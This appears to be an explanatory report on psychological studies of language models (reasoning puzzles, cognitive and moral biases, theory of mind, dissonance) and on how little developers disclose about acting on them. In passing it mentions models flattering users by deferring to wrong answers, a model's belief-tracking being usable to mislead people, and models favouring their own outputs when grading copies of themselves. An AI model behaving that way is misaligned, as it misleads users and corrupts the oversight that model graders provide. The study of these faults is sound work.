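Some of the best-known psychological results about language models have no known effect on training. They concern reasoning errors, moral judgements, word associations, theory of mind (the ability to track what others believe and want), and responses that resemble anxiety or self-justification. None of the researchers reports that a developer changed its training in response, and no developer credits these studies in the accounts discussed so far. A company could still have acted on one of them without announcing it.

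### Errors that disappeared with ChatGPT

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) tested OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 150 puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people would say the camera costs $0.40, but then the potato alone would cost $1.40. The right answer is $0.20. The paper also tested the models on 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers used new versions because the famous originals were probably in the training text.

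| | Puzzles: correct | Puzzles: tempting wrong answer | False assumptions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, but only because they didn't understand the question. The error became more common as models improved, then largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

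The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering the puzzles, which helps but doesn't fully explain the change. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right. Hagendorff and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about the cause. They think size probably doesn't explain the first jump, since OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003. More extensive training on human feedback might have helped. ChatGPT might also have learned from many similar puzzles in its training data, since two solved examples in the prompt raised davinci-003's score on one type of puzzle from 2% to 92%. Such exposure is less likely to explain the results on the questions with false assumptions, which have little in common with one another.

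The study could not have prompted the change, because its first version appeared in December 2022, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November. OpenAI's staff could have read the earlier preprint by Binz and Schulz, which included three of the classic puzzles, but general training is enough to explain the change. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instructed to Bias* that part of GPT-4's training data came from collections of mathematics problems and was meant to improve its reasoning. A model that has learned to set up an equation will solve the potato problem even if nobody at OpenAI knew about the psychological test.

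Without these dates, the case would look like a success for psychology, because researchers described a fault and the next models didn't have it.

### What newer models still get wrong

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, repeated classic cognitive tests on current commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. They then tried less familiar problems. Eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises in probability and 59% on 20 problems with counterintuitive answers. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. Some of the gap may exist simply because the counterintuitive problems are harder.

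A second comparison controls for difficulty better. Apart from one paradox, the models solved well-known problems almost perfectly, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the same problems with a new story. This drop may understate the effect, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problems.

The researchers also altered the Monty Hall problem so that the right answer changed from switching doors to staying, but several models said to switch. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and switching wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other, and the host reveals the other sheep. This would always happen if the contestant had picked the sheep they want, half the time if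 they had picked the car, and never if they had picked the other sheep. The chosen door is therefore twice as likely to hide the sheep they want as the car, so the contestant should stay.

Wrong hints also still lower models' accuracy. It fell by 11% when the prompt included a user's mistaken answer, and by 34% when that answer came with a faulty argument written by another model. Every model was affected, although OpenAI and Anthropic had by then both described training against sycophancy.

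More reasoning doesn't necessarily help with judgements that have no calculable answer. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management decisions in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant. To test for anchoring, for example, one version might first ask whether the manager intends to spend more than 74% of a budget. The bias score is:

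s = k × (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it)/(n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If an anchor raises the average answer from 5 to 8 on an 11-point scale, the score is 0.3.

Of the six biases tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Four others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, though the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, in which the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than those that didn't. GPT-5.1's bias score had an average size of 0.24 with reasoning turned off and 0.30 with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning per question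 on average, however many Kraishan allowed, so the study doesn't show what long deliberation would do. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring items, although five are too few to be sure.

Because of these reversals, a company that read about framing effects in people and trained its model in the opposite direction could make this fault worse.

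### Choices with no right answer

*Instructed to Bias* attributes some biases in language models to developers' own training methods, so developers would seem to have a reason to act on it. Itzhak and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that had also been trained with instruction tuning and, in one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback. One of the biases they tested was belief bias, in which people accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore some diamonds are transparent things" is invalid, since the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. People spot the flaw more easily when the argument uses made-up words such as "zint" and "thade".

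The certainty effect is people's tendency to overvalue guaranteed outcomes. The table shows how scores changed with tuning. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the maximum bias in the human direction.

| Bias | GPT-3 to davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
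| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The results were less consistent for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product changes which of two others people choose. A bias score near zero doesn't always mean that a model reasons well. The original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option in the decoy task, whatever it was, so the inferior product could hardly affect its choice.

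The certainty effect shows why such a result is hard to turn into training data. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If u is the value they place on an amount of money, u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so they should also prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000. People often switch to the $4,000 option here. Switching is inconsistent, but either preference is reasonable if the person keeps to it, because the riskier option pays slightly more on average and the safer one suits someone who can't afford to lose. A developer could penalise switching, but would still have to decide how cautious its model should be with other people's money.

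Itzhak and colleagues considered fine-tuning on their own data and decided this needed more research. The decoy and certainty effects "lack defined truth labels", so there is no correct answer to train on. Belief bias does have correct answers, but they thought training on realistic arguments could improve a model's logic but also harm its common sense.

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* generalizes the objection. A developer can reduce a social bias by balancing the training data, but cognitive biases are pervasive in language, and before removing them someone has to decide which ones a model should keep. Many mental shortcuts work well in ordinary life. According to *CogBias* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether to call them biases or sensible adaptations to the situations people usually face.

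Even the questions with false assumptions raise this problem. One example is a question about which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona, and ChatGPT-4 corrected the mistake. Someone who only wants the name Gaudí might find the correction useful or pedantic. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that overlooking small mistakes can keep a conversation flowing, but they also note that factual errors are a serious problem in language models.

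Later work also makes the cause less clear. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They used three random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Instruction tuning didn't always increase bias. It gave OLMo a reversed certainty effect (from 0.00 to −0.13) but raised its belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53.

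If this holds for commercial models, new instruction data would remove only part of these biases, and a developer would have to change the pretraining text to remove the rest. That is much more expensive than adding a few thousand examples, and hard to justify for a fault with no agreed remedy.

### Moral advice that depends on the wording

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied a bias that would be easier for developers to correct. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and compared the models' answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models showed more omission bias than people did, meaning that they endorsed inaction more often. In social dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people.

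A result like this can have two causes. A model might answer no to "Should I report my colleague?" because it is biased towards inaction or towards the word "no". Asking about the same choice in reverse, as in "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", separates the two. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that the models still favoured inaction and that all of them except GPT-4o also tended to answer no, so the wording could change their advice even when the action was the same. People showed no bias towards "no".

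The researchers traced the biases to the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, a stage developers have a lot of control over. GPT-4o's results suggest that a chatbot doesn't have to be biased toward "no", but they don't show that OpenAI tried to prevent that bias.

The preference for "no" is a fault whatever the right answer to a moral dilemma is. If one user asks whether to report a colleague, another asks whether to keep quiet about the same facts, and the model answers "no" to both, at least one of them has received bad advice. A developer could phrase each dilemma both ways and reward the model for giving compatible answers. Omission bias is harder to correct, because people disagree about when it is worse to act than to do nothing, and a company might prefer a model that is slow to recommend drastic action.

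*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options reversed many of the GPT models' apparent preferences, which gives some reason to doubt any particular result about models' moral views. It is a much weaker objection to the preference for "no", because that finding is itself about sensitivity to wording.

Cheung and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, so the preference may have weakened or disappeared. Maximilian Maier told PsyPost that users should not "uncritically rely" on a language model's advice.

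### Theory of mind

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. A child who understands that other people can be wrong will say the character expects chocolate.

Michal Kosinski, who also co-authored the study of puzzles, gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks to prevent models from answering from memory. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as an unintended by-product of training, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

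Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones. This suggests the model had learned how such stories usually end rather than worked out what the character could see. But Ullman's examples came from GPT-3.5, while Kosinski's best result came from GPT-4.

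*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of tasks to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people. *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT* summarises the results. All three did about as well as people on false beliefs, with nearly perfect scores. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, and the other two were worse. Both GPT models had trouble recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people, but perhaps only because it tended to assume that characters didn't know things. A speaker who commits a faux pas never knows that the remark will hurt, so that assumption always gives the right answer.

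A low score on a theory-of-mind test is more useful to a developer than a high one, which leaves nothing to fix. But the remedy may have little to do with theory of mind. A model that overlooks the word "transparent" in a story could miss a similar detail in a contract. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes starting with stories in which the character's belief is true. A model that fails those has a problem with comprehension, and the other tests can't show whether it understands beliefs.

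That paper presents the tasks as a safety evaluation, not as something to train for. A company might not want the highest possible score, since a model that tracks people's beliefs well could use that ability to mislead them as well as to explain things clearly.

To measure how closely models resemble people across many such tasks, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover theory of mind, moral judgement, physical reasoning and other kinds of common sense. Each experiment was scored by R², which here measures how well a model's average answers track people's, with 1 as a perfect match. The best model averaged 0.59 on text experiments, while two halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.93. Larger and newer models scored higher,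 but their scores rose much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and coding.

One would expect slow improvement if no developer was training for human-like answers, though these tasks might also just be harder to learn. Many have no objectively correct answer, such as deciding who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident. The researchers want to find out where models and people differ, and closer agreement isn't always an improvement, because a model that matched people perfectly would also make their mistakes.

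### Associations, anxiety and dissonance

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair words with social groups, in order to detect associations they may not admit to or even notice. A model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues, who published their study in 2025, designed a version that uses only its choices. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies it to medicine. The model must assign each of a list of words, such as "effective" and "ineffective", to either Western or traditional Chinese medicine. If a and b are the two groups, X the favourable words and Y the unfavourable ones, the score is:

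bias = N(a, X)/[N(a, X) + N(b, X)] + N(b, Y)/[N(a, Y) + N(b, Y)] − 1

N(a, X) is the number of favourable words the model assigns to group a, and the other terms are defined the same way. Suppose a model assigns 9 of 10 favourable words to Western medicine and 8 of 10 unfavourable words to traditional medicine. Its score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A model that assigns every word to the same group scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a preference for one group's name doesn't count as bias.

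The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji describes language models as having an implicit system beneath a more presentable explicit one, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. Jung and colleagues' results fit this description, because models that rejected sexist statements still wrote biased reference letters. But the word test forces the model to choose, while a real user might ask a question that it can answer by saying both treatments have their uses. A developer worried about unfair hiring or medical advice would learn more by testing that advice directly.

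The same article describes a study in which Banaji and colleagues found evidence of "self-love" in GPT, Gemini and Claude, meaning that the models preferred themselves. If the preference extends to judging written work, it could matter more to developers than the word associations do, because they often use one copy of a model to grade another copy's responses.

Banaji also co-wrote a preprint on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the essay's position, especially if they feel they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies in which GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its view of him then shifted in the direction of the essay. The shift was much larger when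 the prompt gave GPT-4o an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers interpret this as a functional equivalent of a human sense of self, but say it is unclear how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the result can be explained without cognition or dissonance. GPT-4o produces its next answer from text that includes the essay, and any effect on its output must come through that text. They add that models respond to wording in many surprising ways, so a larger effect after a choice doesn't require anything like a self.

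Developers do not need to settle this dispute to address a practical concern. A user might ask a model for a persuasive essay and then, in the same conversation, for an impartial assessment of the subject. If the essay request distorts the assessment, developers could measure the distortion directly and train the model to give the assessment it would have given in a new conversation.

Research on anxiety-like responses in language models has led to more suggestions about prompting than about training. Ben-Zion and colleagues studied these responses in 2025. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* mentions research in which models showed a "metaphorical" state of anxiety after reading about traumatic events, and concludes that chatbots may need specific prompting or other adjustments to respond well to anxious people. OpenAI's tests for distress grade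 only what a model tells a distressed user, so they don't measure whether the model itself can be anxious.

### Comparing the explanations

The lack of a repeatable test does not explain most of these cases well. By 2024, Malberg and colleagues had built a benchmark of 30,000 tests for 30 cognitive biases, and both Kraishan and the later study by Itzhak and colleagues used it. The word-association test has a formula and the puzzles are public, so a developer could run any of these tests on a new model within days. As with BBQ, having a test did not guarantee that anyone would train against what it measured.

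General progress best explains why nobody needed to act on the puzzles. It doesn't explain why nobody acted on anchoring, which recent models still show, or on the certainty effect, which GPT-4 still showed. The lack of an agreed right answer better explains the inaction on the certainty and decoy effects, and the researchers gave it as a reason for not training on their data. This explanation also applies to omission bias, but not to anchoring, because everyone can agree that an irrelevant number shouldn't change a budget, even if they disagree about what the budget should be.

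Doubts about validity best explain why the findings on anxiety and dissonance had no known effect on training, because a developer can't easily correct a state that may not exist. Similar doubts apply to theory of mind, but the more basic reason there is that the best-known finding was a success, so it gave developers no failure to correct.

The harm these faults do is hard to judge because only the companies know how often users encounter them. The faults in trick puzzles and essays about Putin probably matter little, but those in moral advice could matter more. In Anthropic's sample, users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. Many of those conversations weren't about moral dilemmas, but a preference for "no" could affect practical advice too.

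Wu and colleagues want to compare human and machine cognition, and Lehr and colleagues were testing a theory from social psychology. Neither group set out to change training, so it would be unfair to count such studies as failed attempts to influence developers. Itzhak and colleagues, by contrast, hope their work will help reduce bias in future models.

The lack of a known effect is hardest to explain for the preference for "no". There is a clear standard of correctness, anyone can repeat the test, the bias could plausibly harm users, and it arises in a stage of training that developers control. The study came out in 2025, so developers have had little time to retrain a model and report it. They may also have fixed the problem while training for consistency in general, or never noticed it.

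## What a developer's silence can show

None of the developers discussed so far has said that it acted on language models' preference for "no", on anchoring or on a personality score. A sceptic can take this as evidence that such findings don't affect training. How strong that evidence is depends on how often developers publicly disclose the findings they use.

### Updating on silence

If developers rarely disclose the findings they use, a developer's silence is only weak evidence that a finding went unused. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that a developer used a certain finding, that developers who use such findings disclose it 20% of the time, and that no developer claims a use that didn't happen. In 100 such cases, developers use the finding in 30, disclosing it in 6 and staying silent in 24. They are also silent in the 70 cases where they didn't use it. The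 finding was therefore used in 24 of the 94 silent cases, so silence lowers the chance that it was used only from 30% to about 26%.

If developers disclosed such use 90% of the time, they would keep quiet about only 3 of the 30. The chance after silence would then be 3 in 73, or about 4%. In general, if p is the chance before looking and d is the disclosure rate:

P(used, given silence) = p(1 − d)/[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

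| Chance before looking | After silence, if developers disclose 20% of uses | 50% of uses | 90% of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 13% |

Nobody knows the value of p or d, but small remaining chances can add up across many findings. If each finding had a 30% starting chance of being used, and developers disclosed 20% of the findings they used, we would expect them to have used about 5 of every 20 findings they never mention. But silence never raises the chance above its starting value, so someone who thinks psychology has a large hidden influence can't use secrecy as evidence for it.

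Developers are probably more likely to disclose training changes for some findings than for others. OpenAI had publicly promised to reduce sycophancy, so it had a strong reason to describe the new reward in GPT-5. It would have much less reason to announce that it had corrected a bias few users had heard of. When a fault is well known, a developer's silence is therefore stronger evidence that it did not change its training.

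### What developers disclose about post-training

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from an annual index that scores AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 companies had published each of 100 kinds of information about their main model. The average score was just under 41. The 2024 average was 58, but the two aren't directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 criteria stayed the same and the group of companies changed.

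Several of the criteria concern post-training:

| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities that post-training aimed to improve | 7 |
| Measures in post-training to reduce risks | 8 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| Tests of whether the measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

About half of the companies described the training stages and their objectives, fewer than in earlier editions. Google, DeepSeek and Writer listed their measures without linking them to particular risks, so it is hard to tell why a company adopted each one.

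Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of their measures. Two of them also account for nearly all the known cases in which a behavioural finding changed a commercial model. Google and Meta may act on research just as often but say less about it, so comparing companies by their public documents would partly measure how open they are.

None of the index's 100 criteria covers the research behind a training choice. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, but a company could score 100 without revealing whether a psychological study had influenced its model.

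Since August 2025, European law has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the required template as a "common minimal baseline". According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the law mainly serves people whose work or personal data may be in the training material. It was not meant for tracing the influence of research.

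Two recent summaries of training content reveal little about whether cognitive-science findings changed how models are trained. OpenAI says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it used earlier models, including GPT-5.6, to generate synthetic data. It lists instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety among the possible uses of such data, and says experienced professionals helped create examples of office work, but it doesn't describe any reward signal. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but not which responses Anthropic preferred. Either summary could read the same even if the company had added thousands of examples to correct a bias.

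Many summaries are harder to find or don't seem to exist. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that Blankvoort and Pandit work on, found 80 summaries but none for another 46 models. It also criticises the published ones as vague and incomplete.

System cards and similar documents can be just as general. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI names broad sources of data, such as the public internet and human trainers, and says that reinforcement learning teaches its reasoning models to think before they answer. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company says its alignment improvements ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning. This confirms that OpenAI made training decisions at both stages, but not what those decisions were.

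Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to make an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. That description would cover the synthetic relationship scenarios, but a reader couldn't tell from it that they existed. Anthropic described them in a separate post about how people ask for guidance. A reader therefore has to search a developer's research posts as well as its formal documents before concluding that it has been silent.

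Outsiders could look for signs of a finding themselves if they had the training data and code, but they rarely get either. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that most models come without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Even models that anyone can download usually lack a full account of their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

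All this suggests that the disclosure rate for an ordinary finding is much closer to 20% than to 90%. If so, developers' silence about anchoring or the preference for "no" is only weak evidence that they ignored these findings.

### Citations and coincidences

The opposite error is to see influence where there was none. A developer may cite a study to justify a change it made for other reasons.

In another invented example, a published study prompted 30 of 100 training changes. Developers cite the study for 18 of those 30 changes and for 21 of the other 70. A citation would then be better evidence of influence than silence, but fewer than half of the citations (18 of 39, or 46%) would reflect real influence.

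The details of a training change can help show whether it came from published research or from the developer's own records. Cheng and colleagues tested models by rewriting each story from the other person's point of view. If a developer's training data contained conflicts rewritten in the same way, the resemblance would be hard to explain by chance. Anthropic instead based its scenarios on the ways its own users pushed back, which suggests that the change came from its own records.

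Academics and developers can also notice the same behaviour independently. They test many of the same models, so a common fault will probably turn up in both sets of results. Publication dates don't show who found it first, since a company may know about a fault for months before disclosing it, and academics may circulate a result before a journal accepts it.

Even if the developer read a study, the study deserves less credit for a correction if the developer would have found the fault without it. If the company's own tests would have exposed the fault a month later, the study brought the correction forward by a month. That might spare many users bad advice, but it is a smaller effect than causing a correction that would never otherwise have been made.

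### Papers, people and advisers

Citation studies give some idea of what research gets the attention of scientists at companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying industry funding mainly from the acknowledgements. Industry-funded papers cited recent work more than unfunded papers did. They also increasingly cited other industry-funded papers, though this preference was small, at about 2%.

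If company researchers read mostly one another's papers, a result in a psychology journal is less likely to reach them. But citations are a poor measure of what happens in training. A researcher can cite a paper that no training team uses, and an engineer can copy a test from a paper without publishing anything. The data also end in 2022, before most psychological studies of chat assistants. In addition, a university scientist may have written a company-funded paper.

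People can bring ideas into a company without leaving a citation. Gnewuch and colleagues mention earlier research which found that 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A psychologist who joins a training team might suggest testing a question in both its positive and negative forms because that is routine in survey design. Her colleagues might never know which studies taught her to do this.

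Joint papers by universities and companies are easier to trace. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites evidence that they are more likely than other papers to produce novel and important knowledge. Several of the main psychological studies of language models had authors at Google DeepMind, so at least some of its employees knew the results before publication. Their authorship does not show whether they passed the results to the people who train Gemini.

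Outside advisers have come closer to the training. The clinicians who helped OpenAI with conversations about distress wrote example responses and rated the results. But OpenAI recruited them for their clinical judgement, and they could have done this work without reading any research on language models.

### The comparison that would settle a case

To show that a finding improved a model, a developer would need to train two versions that differ only in the change the finding suggested. The preference for "no" is a convenient example because contradictions between answers are easy to detect.

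Both versions would start from the same pretrained model and go through the same post-training with the same settings. One would also train on several thousand dilemmas, each worded two ways ("Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?"), and be rewarded for giving compatible advice. The other would train on the same number of dilemmas with the same amount of computing, but without a reward for consistency between wordings. If the second version didn't get this extra training, any improvement in the first might come from practice with dilemmas in general.

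The test should use situations that neither version was trained on, such as medical choices or disputes between neighbours, and some should unfold over several messages. If the ordinary version contradicts itself on 20% of new dilemmas and the specially trained one on 8%, the estimated effect is a reduction of 12 percentage points. The developer should repeat the training with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method can also differ. It should also check for side effects, since a model could avoid contradicting itself by refusing to give advice.

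To test whether the psychological finding added anything, the developer could train a third version with a general method for making answers consistent, such as the one Google researchers tested against sycophancy. If this version did equally well, the developer could have fixed the fault without knowing about the study.

Developers can run comparisons of this kind. The website Sulat reproduces posts, apparently by OpenAI, about a model trained on realistic conversations to reinforce traits such as truthfulness and humility. It did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a version trained with the same amount of computing. If the training had no effect, one would expect roughly half of the evaluations to improve by chance, though scores on evaluations of similar behaviour tend to rise and fall together. When the training covered only conversations about health, the model still improved on tests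 of deception and other faults in unrelated areas. The uncertain origin of the posts is a reason for caution. The comparison tested a whole set of traits, so it can't show that any one study was responsible for the improvement.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had no such comparison for the sycophancy data in Opus 4.7. It did provide part of the necessary documentation by explaining how its study of conversations led to the new scenarios.

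A full trail would begin with a dated internal proposal that names the finding and describes the change. It would also include any earlier notes the team made on the fault, since these could show that the company had already discovered it independently. Training records would then have to show that the new data or reward went into the released model. A proposal written before the change is much better evidence than a citation in the launch announcement, which the company could have added later as a justification.

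Even a complete trail couldn't replace the experiment, since a developer might faithfully follow a psychologist's advice that made no difference.

### Why developers seldom publish either

A second training run takes money and staff time, and customers don't need it. They want to know whether the new model is better, and they can learn that well enough by comparing it with the previous one. Developers also combine many changes in one release. To measure ten changes separately, a company would need the full model and ten more versions, each missing one change. It could save money by repeating only post-training or by using a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the model it sells.

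Competition and legal risk also discourage publication. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits make companies less willing to discuss training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose companies to claims from people the model has harmed. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in one copyright case. An internal memo about a known fault could also create legal risk, since it would show when the company learned of the problem.

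Developers can be open despite these pressures. IBM earned all 34 of the index's points for information about how it built its model, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned at most 3 each. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they buy, so its example might not persuade a company with millions of individual subscribers.

Sometimes a developer may have nothing to publish. An engineer who reads a paper, notices the same fault in a test and adds a few hundred training examples has no particular reason to record whether the paper or the test came first. A year later, even the developer might not know whether the paper mattered.
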